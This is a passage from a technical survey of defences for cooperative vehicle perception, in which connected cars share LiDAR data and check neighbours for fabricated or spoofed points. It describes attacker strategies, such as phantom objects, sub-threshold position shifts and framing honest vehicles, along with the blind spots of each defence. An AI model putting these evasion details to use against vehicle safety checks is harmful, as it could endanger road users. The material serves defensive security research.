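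Suppose two vehicles find an offset between their scans because one sensor has turned by 2 to 5 degrees, while the other is sound. If each vehicle runs this check once and the two checks are independent, they flag only the turned sensor 67% of the time, only the sound one 2.5% of the time, and both or neither in the remaining 31% of cases. In those remaining cases, the vehicles need more scans or a third view.

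## Checking neighbours that may send false data

The 2023 system relies on neighbours to send what their sensors recorded. To catch a neighbour that sends false data, the ego vehicle needs evidence that the neighbour does not control.

### Why a valid signature is not enough

In vehicle networks, the sender digitally signs each message with a secret key, and a certificate from a recognised authority shows that the key belongs to an admitted participant. The receiver can then confirm who sent the message and whether anyone altered it on the way, but not whether the points are true. An admitted participant who fabricates points before signing the message still produces a valid signature. Hallyburton and Pajic therefore regard certificates as protection against outsiders only.

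Another option is to run the perception software in a sealed part of the processor. Zhang, Jin and colleagues consider this difficult to deploy and vulnerable to side-channel attacks, which extract secrets by measuring things such as a chip's timing or power use. It also would not protect against a spoofed sensor, because the sealed software would run as intended on false input.

Inspecting each point cloud on its own is unreliable too. CARLO, an older method for detecting LiDAR spoofing, tests whether laser pulses appear to have passed through a detected object, since a solid car would block them. Against fabricated clouds, it had a true-positive rate of 77.7% and a false-positive rate of 3.9%. When Zhang, Jin and colleagues made the false points more realistic, the true-positive rate fell to 63.8% and the false-positive rate rose to 14.7%. With fully realistic points, CARLO did little better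 than guessing, and the attack still succeeded more than 70% of the time.

Signatures are still useful because they link each message to its sender, which lets a receiver record how reliable each vehicle has been.

### Collaborative Anomaly Detection

Zhang, Jin and colleagues designed Collaborative Anomaly Detection (CAD) to find fabricated data by comparing several vehicles' views. Published in its final form in 2024, it is the baseline for later work on raw points. It uses the three-state occupancy maps described earlier. Let Oᵢ be the ground that vehicle i's map marks as occupied and Fᵢ the ground it marks as free, with the ego vehicle as number 0. The ego vehicle then goes through five steps:

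1. Exchange maps. Each vehicle broadcasts its map and the motion of each occupied region.
2. Synchronise them. The ego vehicle moves every occupied region it receives to the time of its own latest scan.
3. Compare them. Ground that one vehicle marks as occupied and another as free is in conflict: C = ⋃ᵢ,ⱼ (Oᵢ ∩ Fⱼ).
4. Merge them. The ego vehicle keeps its own map whole and adds whatever its neighbours' maps contribute without conflict:
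   O′ = O₀ ∪ [(O₁ ∪ … ∪ Oₙ) \ C \ F₀]
   F′ = F₀ ∪ [(F₁ ∪ … ∪ Fₙ) \ C \ O₀]
5. Test the detections. If Y is the ground inside all the detected boxes, the suspect regions are
   added objects: Y ∩ F′
   removed objects: O′ \ Y

Ground outside both O′ and F′ is unknown. In steps 3 and 5, the software ignores regions below a set area, which allows for small alignment errors. In their slides, Zhang, Jin and colleagues put step 5 simply: a detected object on free ground suggests an added object, and occupied ground with no detected object suggests a removed one. (One sentence in the paper reverses the rule for added objects, but the formula is correct.)

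Suppose the neighbour in the opposite lane adds a false car to its point cloud, 12 metres ahead of the ego vehicle. The detector runs on the merged points and draws a box covering about 8 square metres. The ego vehicle's own scan shows open road there, so the whole box lies on free ground and triggers an alarm.

If the false car is behind a parked lorry, the ego vehicle's map marks that ground as unknown and cannot expose it, but the map of an honest third vehicle with a view of the area can. In a test with recordings from real cars, a third car's map revealed a false car in the victim's blind spot.

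Hiding an object is harder for the attacker, who cannot delete the points that other vehicles recorded. When the attacking vehicle left the object out of its own point cloud, the object disappeared from the merged detections in only 5% of trials. The successful attacks added false points that stopped the detector from recognising the object. The honest vehicles' maps still marked the object's location as occupied, so the lack of a detection box there revealed the attack.

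A careful attacker will also send a false map that agrees with everyone else's. Step 3 will then find no conflict, so detection depends on step 5. Zhang, Jin and colleagues assumed such an attacker in their tests. When vehicles share raw points, the ego vehicle could make this attack harder by building each neighbour's map itself from the points it receives. A phantom object in the points would then appear as occupied ground in the sender's map, which would conflict with an honest vehicle's map that marks the same ground as free. This would require more computing for each neighbour, and Zhang, Jin and colleagues did not test it.

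### Why the ego vehicle's map takes priority

In step 4, neighbours can fill in areas that the ego vehicle has not observed, but they cannot overwrite its map. This follows from the threat model, in which the ego vehicle and its sensors are not compromised.

The rule also limits the damage a false map can do. Even if an attacker could create enough conflicts to remove most of the neighbours' ground from the merged map, the ego vehicle's own map would remain, and any conflict with it would identify the attacker. With only that map, CAD's true-positive rate for objects added to raw points is 71.7%, compared with 80.9% when honest neighbours' maps are available.

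The 2023 system, by contrast, trusts the neighbour. Each design fails when its trusted source is wrong. If a roadside spoofer puts a phantom into the ego vehicle's scan, CAD keeps it in the merged map as occupied ground, no matter how many neighbours record open road. Step 3 reports a conflict, but step 5 raises no alarm because the box is on occupied ground. CAD stops trusting the ego vehicle's map only if a separate detector has found that the vehicle's LiDAR is compromised.

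### What CAD detected

Zhang, Jin and colleagues tested CAD on 300 simulated scenarios with added objects and 300 with removed ones. Each scenario had three to five connected vehicles, including one attacker.

| Shared data and attack | Attacks that fooled the detector | Attacks caught by CAD | True-positive rate | False-positive rate | True-positive rate, ego map only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
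| Raw points, object added | 86.0% | 83.8% | 80.9% | 2.0% | 71.7% |
| Raw points, object removed | 87.3% | 81.2% | 38.0% | 5.6% | 24.0% |
| Features, object added | 90.0% | 83.4% | 80.1% | 2.0% | 70.4% |
| Features, object removed | 99.3% | 83.6% | 42.5% | 2.2% | 28.7% |

The true-positive rate covers every wrong detection in the scan, including the detector's ordinary mistakes. Many of these mistakes are missed objects beyond the range of the maps, which explains most of the low 38.0% rate for removed objects. The share of attacks caught counts only alarms at the place the attacker targeted, and by that measure CAD did almost as well with removed objects as with added ones.

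The paper's abstract gives a higher detection rate of 91.5%, with a false-positive rate of 3%. The results section gives "around 90%", and no row of the table matches either detection rate. The abstract's figure may leave out attacks that failed to fool the detector. Dividing the attacks caught by the attacks that worked, and averaging the four rows above, gives about 92%. The paper does not confirm this calculation, so 83.8% for added objects and 81.2% for removed ones are the safer figures for raw points. The false-positive rate for removed objects is also higher than the abstract's 3%.

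These results are for vehicles. For pedestrians, the true-positive rates were similar, at 78.4% for added and 38.2% for removed ones, but the false-positive rates rose to 14.5% and 13.9%. The paper prints the labels for these pairs in reverse. CAD measures conflicts by area, and a small mapping error can cover as much area as a person, so a threshold low enough to detect a pedestrian also flags many harmless errors.

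On a test track, Zhang, Jin and colleagues recorded eight scenarios with three connected cars and then applied the attacks to the recordings. CAD had a true-positive rate of 85.3% and a false-positive rate of 2.6%. Its alarms came an average of 1.5 seconds before the collision or hard braking. The whole check took 92 milliseconds, slightly less than the time between LiDAR sweeps.

CAD is more reliable at finding areas with suspect data than at identifying the vehicle that sent it. The ego vehicle can take a majority vote among its neighbours, but the vote fails unless most vehicles are honest. Other defences try to identify the dishonest vehicle directly.

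### Agreement among random groups

Li, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *Among Us*, look for a group of neighbours that contains no attacker. Their method, ROBOSAC, uses the ego vehicle's own detections as the reference:

1. Detect objects from the ego vehicle's data alone.
2. Choose s neighbours at random, combine their features with the ego vehicle's, and detect objects again.
3. Accept the group if the two sets of detections are similar enough.
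4. Otherwise choose another group, up to N times, then fall back on the ego vehicle's own detections.

If a share η of the neighbours are attackers, a random group of s contains none with probability (1 − η)ˢ. The probability of finding at least one such group in N attempts is

p = 1 − [1 − (1 − η)ˢ]ᴺ

If 20% of the neighbours are attackers and ROBOSAC tests them in groups of five, 12 attempts are enough for a 99% chance of finding a group with no attackers. If 40% are attackers, it takes 57 attempts. When the share is unknown, ROBOSAC first tests all the neighbours together, then tries smaller groups if that fails.

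The formula works best when there are many neighbours, because it treats each choice as independent. Suppose there are five neighbours, one of them an attacker, and the ego vehicle wants a group of four. The formula gives nine attempts for a 99% chance of finding a group without the attacker, but only one of the five possible groups qualifies. Nine random attempts would find it 87% of the time, and raising that to 99% would take 21 attempts. With so few neighbours, it is better to try each group once.

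The similarity threshold is a more serious problem. It has to allow for objects that only the neighbours can see, so a single false or missing object can go undetected.

*CP-Guard+* (Hu, Tao and colleagues, 2025) avoids repeated attempts by subtracting each neighbour's features from the ego vehicle's and training a classifier to recognise the differences that attacks cause. In simulation, the classifier found 82% of attackers when they made the smallest changes tested and 97% when the changes were two and a half times as large. It wrongly flagged about 0.1% of honest vehicles. One attacker making the larger changes reduced average precision at 50% overlap from 80 to 25 without a defence, to 62 with ROBOSAC and to 72 with CP-Guard+.

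He, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *GLST* that several attackers can also defeat a method that relies on one measure of agreement. If the attackers' false features resemble one another, they form a false consensus that makes each attacker look reliable. GLST combines three measures: overall similarity, similarity in regions where the ego vehicle is uncertain, and similarity of spatial patterns. With four attackers, it kept average precision at 30% overlap at 0.69, while the older defences lost much more. The attackers worked independently, so the test does not show how GLST would handle a coordinated group.

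### Trust scores kept over time

A receiver can also judge a neighbour by its record. In MATE, a system by Hallyburton and Pajic, a central computer compares the objects each vehicle tracks with those the vehicle should have reported, given the field-of-view estimate described earlier. It then updates the vehicle's trust score, which ranges from 0 to 1, and keeps a similar score for each object. The computer gives low-scoring vehicles less influence on the merged picture and flags or removes low-scoring objects.

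MATE gives no vehicle special status, but it assumes that the central computer has not been compromised. In CARLA simulations, MATE removed 94% of the error that attacks added to the merged picture and identified compromised vehicles with almost 90% accuracy.

*Don't Let One Lie Survive A Hundred Truths* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) describes a weakness in this approach. A single score for each vehicle combines evidence about all the objects it reports, so one persistent false report can go unnoticed among many true ones.

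Suppose a neighbour correctly reports 20 objects in every sweep but always leaves out a pedestrian. A simple trust score is α / (α + β), where α counts supporting evidence and β counts contradicting evidence, both starting at 1. After ten sweeps, the score is 201/212, or 0.95. Waiting longer doesn't help, because true reports accumulate 20 times as fast as contradictions. A separate score for the neighbour's reports about the pedestrian would be 1/12, or 0.08, after the same sweeps.

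The new method, SABER, keeps such separate scores, but only where it finds a suspicious pattern:

1. Maintain a general trust score for each vehicle, as in MATE.
2. For each vehicle and nearby object, keep a running total of suspicious reports. The total rises when the vehicle omits an object it should see or reports one that has no support, and falls otherwise.
3. When the total reaches a threshold, start a separate trust score for that vehicle's reports about that object.
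4. Limit the vehicle's overall trust to the lowest of its separate scores, and flag the vehicle if the result falls below a fixed value.

The running total S in step 2 changes after each report as follows:

S_new = max(0, S_old + ℓ)

where ℓ is ln(p₁/p₀) after a suspicious report and ln((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)) after a normal one. Here p₀ is the usual rate of suspicious reports from honest vehicles, and p₁ is the higher rate that the test should detect. If p₀ is 0.1 and p₁ is 0.5, a suspicious report adds 1.61 and a normal one subtracts 0.59. Three normal reports therefore cancel one mistake, while three suspicious reports in a row raise the total to 4.8.

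In step 3, SABER compares the vehicle's reports with evidence from all the others. It weights each comparison in proportion to |2q − 1|, where q is the others' estimate of the probability that the object exists. Leaving out the pedestrian therefore has 80% of the maximum weight when the others are 90% sure that the pedestrian exists, and no weight when they are evenly divided. The estimate excludes the vehicle under assessment so that it cannot support its own false claims. Without this exclusion, and with the same threshold, detection of attackers who hid an object fell from 90% to 6%, and detection of those who added one fell from 100% to zero.

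Liu, Wang and colleagues compared SABER with older defences on simulated scenes with three to five vehicles. The table shows the share of vehicles flagged after the attacker falsified one object for ten frames. LUCIA, a 2025 defence, scores vehicles by how much their features disagree.

| Defence | Shared data | Object removed: attackers flagged | Object removed: honest vehicles flagged | Object added: attackers flagged | Object added: honest vehicles flagged |
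|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATE | Boxes | 97% | 15% | 11% | 10% |
| SABER | Boxes | 90% | 3% | 100% | 6% |
| ROBOSAC | Features | 4% | 4% | 2% | 2% |
| LUCIA | Features | 30% | 28% | 27% | 27% |
| MATE | Features | 95% | 26% | 34% | 21% |
| SABER | Features | 86% | 1% | 88% | 1% |

The rows for features use the targeted attack that Zhang, Jin and colleagues developed. Against a single false object, ROBOSAC and LUCIA did no better than chance, flagging the attacker about as often as they flagged honest vehicles. MATE caught slightly more of the attackers who hid an object than SABER did, but it flagged far more honest vehicles. Making MATE stricter did not bring it level with SABER. With boxes and a fourfold penalty for contradictions, MATE caught only 36% of attackers who added an object and flagged 32% of honest vehicles.

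However, LUCIA flagged more attackers than SABER (91% versus 86%) in another attack, which altered the whole feature map to hide one object.

SABER needs time to gather evidence. The test uses ten frames, which take one second at ten sweeps a second. A car at 60 km/h travels 17 metres in that time. Attacks lasting one or two frames may end before the score falls, and an attacker can delay detection by switching targets. SABER may fail to settle a dispute when only one honest vehicle can see the ground. Liu, Wang and colleagues also exclude attackers who hide an object by falsely claiming that it was outside their field of view.

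### When the ego vehicle may be wrong too

ROBOSAC, CP-Guard+ and GLST all use the ego vehicle's data as a reference, which is unsafe if someone has spoofed its LiDAR. *All Vehicles Can Lie* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, March 2026) proposes PRBI, a method that does not assume the ego vehicle's data is trustworthy. PRBI compares new detections with the last set it accepted, assuming that a street changes little between frames.

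It measures how similar two sets of detections are by dividing the number of matching boxes by the number of distinct boxes in both sets:

similarity = M / (A + B − M)

where A and B are the numbers of boxes in the two sets and M is the number that match. Without an attack, the average similarity between successive frames was about 0.8. Under attack, it rarely exceeded 0.3.

When similarity drops below a threshold, PRBI puts the most suspicious vehicles in one group and the rest in another. It detects objects from each group's combined features and compares the results with the last accepted set. If a group passes, every vehicle in it receives a pass. A group containing an attacker should never pass, so vehicles with no passes become suspects.

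The share of passes also gives an estimate of the number of attackers. A random group leaves out any one attacker about half the time, so it leaves out all k attackers with probability about 2⁻ᵏ. If a quarter of the results are passes, the estimate is log₂ 4 = 2 attackers.

With five vehicles, PRBI needed an average of 2.5 checks per frame, compared with 7.1 for ROBOSAC. PRBI identified every attacker, usually within two to four frames, and misclassified at most 6% of honest vehicles. When two attackers used one standard method, average precision at 50% overlap fell from 80.7 to 17.0. PRBI raised it to 68.9, compared with 56.4 for a vehicle on its own.

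PRBI's estimate takes much longer to settle in larger groups. It needed about 100 frames with 15 vehicles and up to 500 frames (50 seconds at ten frames a second) with 20.

The attacks in these tests disrupted detections across the whole scene, and PRBI's similarity measure would probably miss a more selective attack. Suppose the last accepted frame had ten boxes and an attacker hides only one of them, a pedestrian. The other nine still match, so the similarity is 9/10, higher than the normal average. The altered frame would pass and become the reference for the next one. The method also assumes the first frame is correct, so it offers little protection if the attack is already under way when the vehicles begin sharing data.

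### Defences for raw point clouds

Most of these methods were developed for features or boxes, and only CAD has published results for raw points.

| Defence | Tested on | What it trusts |
|---|---|---|
| CAD (2024) | Raw points, features and boxes | The ego vehicle's map |
| ROBOSAC (2023) | Features | The ego vehicle's detections |
| CP-Guard+ (2025) | Features | The ego vehicle's features |
| GLST (2026) | Features | The ego vehicle's features |
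| MATE (2025) | Tracked objects, later boxes and features | The central computer |
| SABER (2026) | Boxes and features | The ego vehicle's computer, but no single neighbour |
| PRBI (2026) | Features | The first frame, then the last accepted one |

Some of the other methods could be adapted to raw points. SABER handles features by running the detector separately on each neighbour's data and comparing the boxes. An ego vehicle that receives raw points could do the same with each neighbour's scan, but this would require one extra detector run per neighbour. ROBOSAC and PRBI also compare finished detections, so their grouping methods should work with raw points too, although they would still be poor at finding a single false object.

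CP-Guard+ would be harder to transfer to raw point clouds because its classifier is trained to detect the traces that attackers leave when they alter features directly. With raw points, the ego vehicle computes the features itself, so a realistic false car may leave no such traces.

CAD and SABER complement each other in a system that shares raw points, although no published test combines them. CAD can raise an alarm within one sweep, and SABER's scores could identify a neighbour that repeatedly sends false data about the same object.

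## When the check misses an error or blames the wrong vehicle

Even accurate scans from different vehicles never match exactly, so every check has to allow disagreement up to some limit. The check misses false data that stays within that limit. It may also lead the other vehicles to distrust a vehicle whose scan is accurate but differs from theirs by more than the limit.

### Errors too small to count

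CAD compares detected boxes with maps of free and occupied ground, and ignores conflicts smaller than a set area. Zhang, Jin and colleagues tested a range of values for this limit to see how detection and false alarms changed, but did not prescribe one. *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (Zhang, Zhang and Mao, 2026) puts the limit at about 2.7 square metres.

Suppose false data from a neighbour moves a car 4 metres long and 1.8 metres wide from its true position in the merged picture. The shifted box covers a strip of road where there is no car. The strip's area is the shift times the car's width if the shift is lengthwise, or the shift times the car's length if it is sideways.

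| Shift | Ground in conflict | Limit of 2.7 m² | Limit of 1.7 m² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m lengthwise | 0.9 m² | Ignored | Ignored |
| 1 m lengthwise | 1.8 m² | Ignored | Flagged |
| 0.5 m sideways | 2.0 m² | Ignored | Flagged |
| 1 m sideways | 4.0 m² | Flagged | Flagged |

The last column uses the limit from the paper's experimental settings, which differs from the one in its main text. With the higher limit, the car could move 1.5 metres lengthwise or almost 0.7 metres sideways without triggering an alarm.

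The real conflict is often smaller than in the table, because the calculation assumes that an honest map marks the whole strip as free. If the car appears to shift away from the ego vehicle, the strip lies in the car's shadow, which the ego vehicle's map marks as unknown. The near side of the real car then sticks out of the box, and CAD's test for removed objects could detect that. But if the ego vehicle sees only the car's side and rear, its map marks a triangle of 3.6 square metres as occupied, and a sideways shift of 0.5 metres leaves about 1.7 square metres of it outside the box.

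A pedestrian half a metre square covers only 0.25 square metres, so either limit would hide a complete false pedestrian.

Defences that match boxes can also miss a sideways shift in a car's reported position. In the tests of SABER, Liu and colleagues treated two boxes as the same object if they overlapped by at least 30%, and applied the same rule to MATE and ROBOSAC. After a sideways shift of 0.5 metres, the true and false boxes still overlap by 57%, so the false report counts as agreement. The false box could shift 0.97 metres before the two stopped matching.

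Comparing whole feature maps does not help either. Zhang, Zhang and Mao found that shifting a car changed about 50 of the 140,000 locations in the feature map. LUCIA's average trust score fell only from 0.509 to 0.494.

### What a small shift does to driving

A half-metre error in one sweep rarely matters by itself, but a vehicle uses other cars' successive positions to estimate their motion, then plans around their predicted paths. If a car in the next lane seems to drift 0.5 metres sideways in 0.3 seconds, its apparent sideways speed is 1.7 m/s. At that speed, it would move 3.3 metres sideways in two seconds, almost the full width of a 3.5-metre lane.

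In tests published in May 2026, Zhang, Zhang and Mao limited the shift to 0.5 metres per frame over three frames. On simulated recordings, the predicted path of the shifted car came within 3 metres of the victim in 19% to 50% of cases, depending on the perception model and the attacker's knowledge. Without an attack, the closest predicted distance was typically about 4.6 metres. On recordings of real traffic from V2X-Real, the share was 7% to 11%, so the attack may be less dangerous on ordinary roads than in simulation.

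The same researchers also ran a closed-loop simulation in CARLA, in which the vehicle's reactions affect what happens next. In 12 runs on a clear road, false data made a car in the next lane appear to move into the victim's lane. The victim braked without reason in nine of the runs, and the attack cut its speed by an average of 11.7 km/h, or 52%, within a second.

In ten other runs, a stopped vehicle partly blocked the lane, but the false data showed it out of the way. The victim braked late in four of these runs. The time left before a collision fell from 2.6 seconds to less than 1.5, and some runs ended in a crash. With so few runs, the 95% confidence intervals are wide, at roughly 43% to 95% for needless braking and 12% to 74% for late braking.

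Some attack runs failed because the tracker smoothed out the shift or the planner already had enough room. Smoothing and extra room also protect against accidental errors, but they cannot replace a check on the shared data.

### Checking only the objects that matter

Zhang, Zhang and Mao propose a defence called PoseGuard, which looks closely at a few objects instead of averaging over the whole scene:

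1. Select the objects whose predicted paths come close to the ego vehicle's planned path. One way is to move each box by about half a metre and see whether the driving decision could change.
2. Detect each selected object twice, once from everyone's data and once from the ego vehicle's data alone. If the two boxes agree, accept the object.
3. If they disagree, cut out each vehicle's features around the object and compare them in pairs. Raise an alarm if the difference is unusually large.

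Restricting the comparison to a box around the object makes the altered features stand out. The signal was three to nine times as strong as the normal variation between vehicles inside the box, but only about as strong across the whole map.

The table shows how many attacks each defence detected at a false-positive rate of 5%. Random guessing at that rate would detect 5% of attacks. MADE, an older defence, looks for unusual differences between the features with and without each vehicle's contribution.

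| Test | CAD | LUCIA | MADE | PoseGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single frames, shifts of 0.5–2 m, simulated | 47–73% | 7–10% | 8–9% | 96–99% |
| Single frames, V2X-Real | 22% | 7% | 7% | 81% |
| Driving sequences, shifts up to 0.5 m, simulated | 5–13% | 5–9% | 7–8% | 58–84% |
| Driving sequences, V2X-Real | 6–7% | 4% | 6% | 49–53% |

CAD detected large shifts reasonably well in simulation, but it caught at most 13% of the small shifts used in the driving sequences. It did worse on real recordings, whatever the size of the shift, because occupancy maps made from real scans disagreed even without an attack. PoseGuard did much better throughout but still missed about half of the attacks in the real driving sequences. It raised an alarm in all 22 closed-loop runs.

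These figures cover only the third step. The researchers assumed that the first two had picked out the affected object, so the table does not show how often the complete system would miss an attack or raise a false alarm. A 5% false-positive rate is also high for a check that runs ten times a second. If errors were independent between sweeps, each object that reached the third step would cause a false alarm every two seconds on average. The first two steps are therefore essential because they keep most objects from reaching the third.

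Another weakness of PoseGuard is that it mainly detects unusually strong features, which the most successful attacks produced. In the single-frame tests, it caught only 9% to 15% of attacks whose false features had normal strength. Those attacks were less reliable, placing the car accurately in 42% to 68% of simulated cases, compared with 75% to 94% for the stronger ones. PoseGuard therefore makes attacks harder but does not rule them out. It also does not specify how the vehicle should correct the car's position after an alarm.

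### When a truthful vehicle disagrees

Because an object can look different from different sides, a vehicle directly behind it may fail to detect it while vehicles to the side detect it clearly. None of the vehicles has falsified its data, but a defence that flags outliers as suspect will flag the vehicle behind.

Liu and colleagues, who later developed SABER, showed that an attacker can deliberately make a defence penalise an honest vehicle. Their attack, TrustFlip, uses a physical object that one honest vehicle tends to miss and others tend to detect. The attacker sends no false messages and controls no vehicle in the network. The damage comes from the defence, which reduces the honest vehicle's influence or excludes it.

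The researchers tested several versions of the object in simulated traffic. The table covers all 430 scenarios. It gives the highest rate at which each defence flagged or suppressed the targeted vehicle, and the rate in the same setting with an ordinary car in place of the object. The last column adds TrustReflect, a remedy from the same paper.

| Defence | Shared data | Ordinary car | TrustFlip | TrustFlip with TrustReflect |
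|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATE | Boxes | 13% | 88% | 29% |
| MADE | Features | 10% | 52% | 9% |
| LUCIA | Features | 37% | 57% | 10% |
| CAD | Boxes and maps | Not reported | 51% | Under 1% |

The figure for MATE, 87.76% before rounding, is the share of ten-frame sequences that ended with the honest vehicle's trust below the threshold. The highest success rate against any defence rose to 91% when the attacker could choose favourable scenarios. The CAD figure instead counts frames in which CAD reported a conflict at the object's location.

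On V2X-Real, MATE flagged the targeted vehicle in 55% of sequences with the attacker's object and in 28% of sequences with an ordinary car and no attacker. The gap was smaller because noise in the real recordings interrupted the evidence against the vehicle and created unrelated disagreements.

Losing an honest neighbour's data can reduce detection accuracy. When Liu and colleagues excluded the targeted vehicle from every frame of ordinary traffic, average precision fell by 4.8 to 10.6 points, depending on the perception model. The loss was greatest where that vehicle saw areas the others could not. The loss during the attacks was smaller, at up to 6 points over the full set of scenarios, because none of the defences removes a vehicle permanently and MATE only reduces its weight. In scenarios chosen to suit the attack, the loss reached 13 points.

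The physical evidence is more limited. Liu and colleagues built full-size prototypes of two designs and scanned them on a closed road with everything stationary. A detector missed the prototypes from behind but found them from the side. This shows that the difference in views can occur with a real LiDAR, but the researchers did not test whether it would make moving vehicles exclude one another. They also designed the objects on the assumption that the attacker fully knew the perception model, the defence and its thresholds.

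### Leaving disputed ground out of the score

TrustReflect lets a vehicle admit that part of its view is uncertain. It adds one field to each message and works in three steps:

1. Each vehicle runs the group's defence on its own perception, to see whether it would look suspicious to the others.
2. If it would, the vehicle finds the region responsible and marks it as uncertain in a mask sent with its data. In the tests, a vehicle did this after two consecutive frames of disagreement.
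3. The receivers leave that region out when they calculate the vehicle's trust. They also ignore its data there when they merge everyone's views.

The vehicle therefore keeps its influence over the rest of the scene. Across the defences and objects tested, TrustReflect cut the attack's success rate by 35% to 100%. It also reduced false blame in ordinary traffic. With an ordinary car in place, for example, it lowered the share of targeted vehicles that LUCIA flagged from 37% to 11%.

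Better trust scores did not always improve detection. TrustReflect raised average precision by 3.2 points with CAD in one test, but by less than one point in MATE's worst case. With MATE and another object, precision fell by 1.1 points.

A dishonest vehicle can also use the mask to withhold data about a real object, though it cannot add a false one because receivers ignore its data in the masked region. A neighbour that sees a pedestrian could mark that part of the road as uncertain without lowering its trust score. Liu and colleagues leave this case out of their threat model. SABER has a similar gap for false claims about the field of view.

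An honest vehicle could also mask its own accurate data if dishonest vehicles outnumber honest ones around a disputed object, because it would disagree with the majority. The tests measured how well TrustReflect protected honest vehicles, but not how many dishonest ones escaped detection once disputed areas no longer counted. Until someone measures that, a receiver should treat masked areas as unknown rather than free space.

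### Sensitivity and blame

A defence that reacts strongly to one missing object will catch an attacker who hides it, but will also blame an honest vehicle that fails to detect it. MATE flagged 97% of attackers who left one object out of their reports for ten frames. In an idealised test, Liu and colleagues deleted one object from an honest vehicle's detections, as if its detector had missed it, and MATE flagged that vehicle 98% of the time. Both cases give the receiver the same evidence, that a vehicle with a clear view has not reported an object others can see, so adjusting the threshold cannot separate them.

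Penalizing contradictions more heavily catches more attackers only up to a point, and it flags more honest vehicles. In the tests that accompanied SABER, Liu and colleagues doubled the weight that MATE gives to contradictions. MATE then detected 99.8% of attackers who removed an object, up from 97.2%, but it also flagged 22.6% of honest vehicles, up from 14.5%. Doubling the weight again caught no more attackers and raised the share of honest vehicles flagged to 31%.

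Some defences protect honest vehicles by ignoring small disagreements. TrustFlip had little effect on ROBOSAC because ROBOSAC compares whole scenes, and one object barely changes the result. ROBOSAC misses single false objects for the same reason. With LUCIA, averaging features over larger areas reduced wrongful blame but also smoothed away the evidence LUCIA needs to detect an attack.

SABER improves the balance by taking into account how far away honest errors usually are and how long they last. In Liu and colleagues' measurements, most were brief and more than 50 metres away, so SABER focuses on errors that are close and persistent. A difference caused by viewpoint can also be close, and it may last as long as the vehicles keep their relative positions. The researchers did not test SABER against TrustFlip, but its rules suggest that it would also come to distrust the honest vehicle.

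Because attackers are rare, most flagged vehicles can be honest even when the false-alarm rate is low. Suppose one vehicle in 1,000 sends false data. Before any attack began, SABER flagged 1.5% of honest vehicles and MATE flagged 23%. At those rates, SABER would flag the attacker and about 15 honest vehicles, so roughly 94% of the vehicles it flagged would be honest. MATE would flag about 230 honest vehicles.

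A system can limit the harm from these mistakes by using separate thresholds for marking an area as uncertain and for excluding a vehicle. Marking an area as uncertain may mean a few seconds of slower driving, so a small disagreement is enough. Excluding a vehicle discards all its other data, so that decision should require repeated evidence from several viewpoints.

Sharing more data for the checks also carries a risk. Tao, Hu and colleagues (2026) found in *Learning Mutual View Information Graph for Adaptive Adversarial Collaborative Perception* that shared occupancy maps can reveal where the checks are weak.

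### What carries over to raw points

The tests of PoseGuard and TrustFlip used intermediate or late fusion. Some of the results should still apply when vehicles share raw points, but others depend on the kind of data shared.

CAD's blind spot should remain, because CAD compares boxes with areas of ground whatever data the vehicles send. But raw points allow a finer test. If false points place the side of a car half a metre too close, the ego vehicle's laser pulses will have passed through them on the way to the real car, which contradicts the false points even if the area involved is small.

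Such a test needs good alignment, because at 20 metres the margins calculated earlier for noise, point spacing and pose error add up to 46 centimetres, only slightly less than the shift. A wrong pose is unlikely to explain the shift if everything else in the two scans lines up.

The first two steps of PoseGuard would transfer easily to shared point clouds. The ego vehicle would run its detector on the merged points and again on its own points alone, then compare the boxes for objects near its path. The third step would probably work less well because the ego vehicle would calculate the features itself, so a sender could make them unusually strong only by adding extra points. Realistic false points would produce features similar to the normal-strength ones that PoseGuard mostly missed. Comparing the measured surfaces directly would be a better third step.

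Sharing raw points should prevent much of the wrongful blame. Many of TrustFlip's disagreements arose because a detector failed to recognise an object that the laser had hit. If the ego vehicle repeats the neighbour's analysis, as in the system by Zhang, Li and colleagues, the laser returns from that object still count as evidence. The results for CAD support this, since an object that still looked occupied from behind did not create the conflict that CAD detects.

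The exception is an object that returns almost no laser light in one direction, such as a thin panel seen edge-on. A vehicle to the side records a solid surface, while a vehicle behind records open road on both sides of the panel. Both point clouds are accurate but contradict each other. If the ego vehicle is to the side, the 2023 decision tree would probably classify the panel as a phantom and delete it.

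Requiring ground returns before calling an area clear does not solve this, because the vehicle behind still records the ground around the panel. The margin for noise and point spacing is wider than the panel, so the two scans cannot show whether the panel is there. The ego vehicle should keep the obstacle and mark it as unverified until a vehicle at another angle scans the same spot.

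## Turning disagreement into an unsafe region

After comparing the scans, the ego vehicle needs one map of the ground it must stay out of. Zhang, Li and colleagues form this unsafe region by intersection. A place is unsafe only if it lies in an occupied area, the ground that an obstacle covers or hides, in both vehicles' scans:

unsafe region = (A₁ ∪ A₂ ∪ …) ∩ (B₁ ∪ B₂ ∪ …)

Here A₁, A₂, … are the ego vehicle's occupied areas, and B₁, B₂, … are the neighbour's. With several neighbours, the place has to lie in an occupied area of every one, so a single scan with no obstacle there is enough to clear it.

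### What the intersection keeps and removes

In the earlier street example, the ego vehicle is at (0, 0), the pedestrian, a flat panel half a metre wide, is at (20, 0), and the neighbour is at (40, 3.5). The ego vehicle's occupied area begins at the pedestrian and widens with distance. With a LiDAR range of 100 metres, it covers 120 square metres, nearly all of it shadow. The neighbour's area also begins at the pedestrian but extends the other way, towards the ego vehicle. With the 0.19-metre margin for noise and point spacing, the two areas overlap only in a patch about 0.9 metres wide and 0.4 metres deep, so the rule keeps the pedestrian and clears the shadow.

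If a spoofer puts a phantom at (12, 0) on an empty road, the ego vehicle's occupied area begins at x = 12. The neighbour has none, so the intersection is empty and the phantom disappears.

Now suppose the false points at (12, 0) hide the real pedestrian at (20, 0). The ego vehicle's area again begins at x = 12, and the pedestrian stands in the shadow of the false points. Without the margins, the intersection is a four-sided patch of about 1.1 square metres with corners at (20, 0.25), (20, −0.25), (19.2, −0.40) and (16.4, −0.34). The patch includes the pedestrian but not the false points.

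In the CARLA scenes, the intersection was empty for the phantom and contained an unsafe region in the other three cases, as it should.

### Theorem 1

According to Theorem 1 in the 2023 paper, if an obstacle's outline lies entirely on ground that both scans cover, the intersection contains that outline under any of the three attacks in the threat model. "Cover" must mean "have within range" here, because the proof includes obstacles that one vehicle cannot see. Unlike Lemma 1, the theorem allows obstacles to stand in one another's shadows.

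The proof shows that each vehicle's occupied areas, taken together, contain the obstacle. If both sets contain it, so does their intersection.

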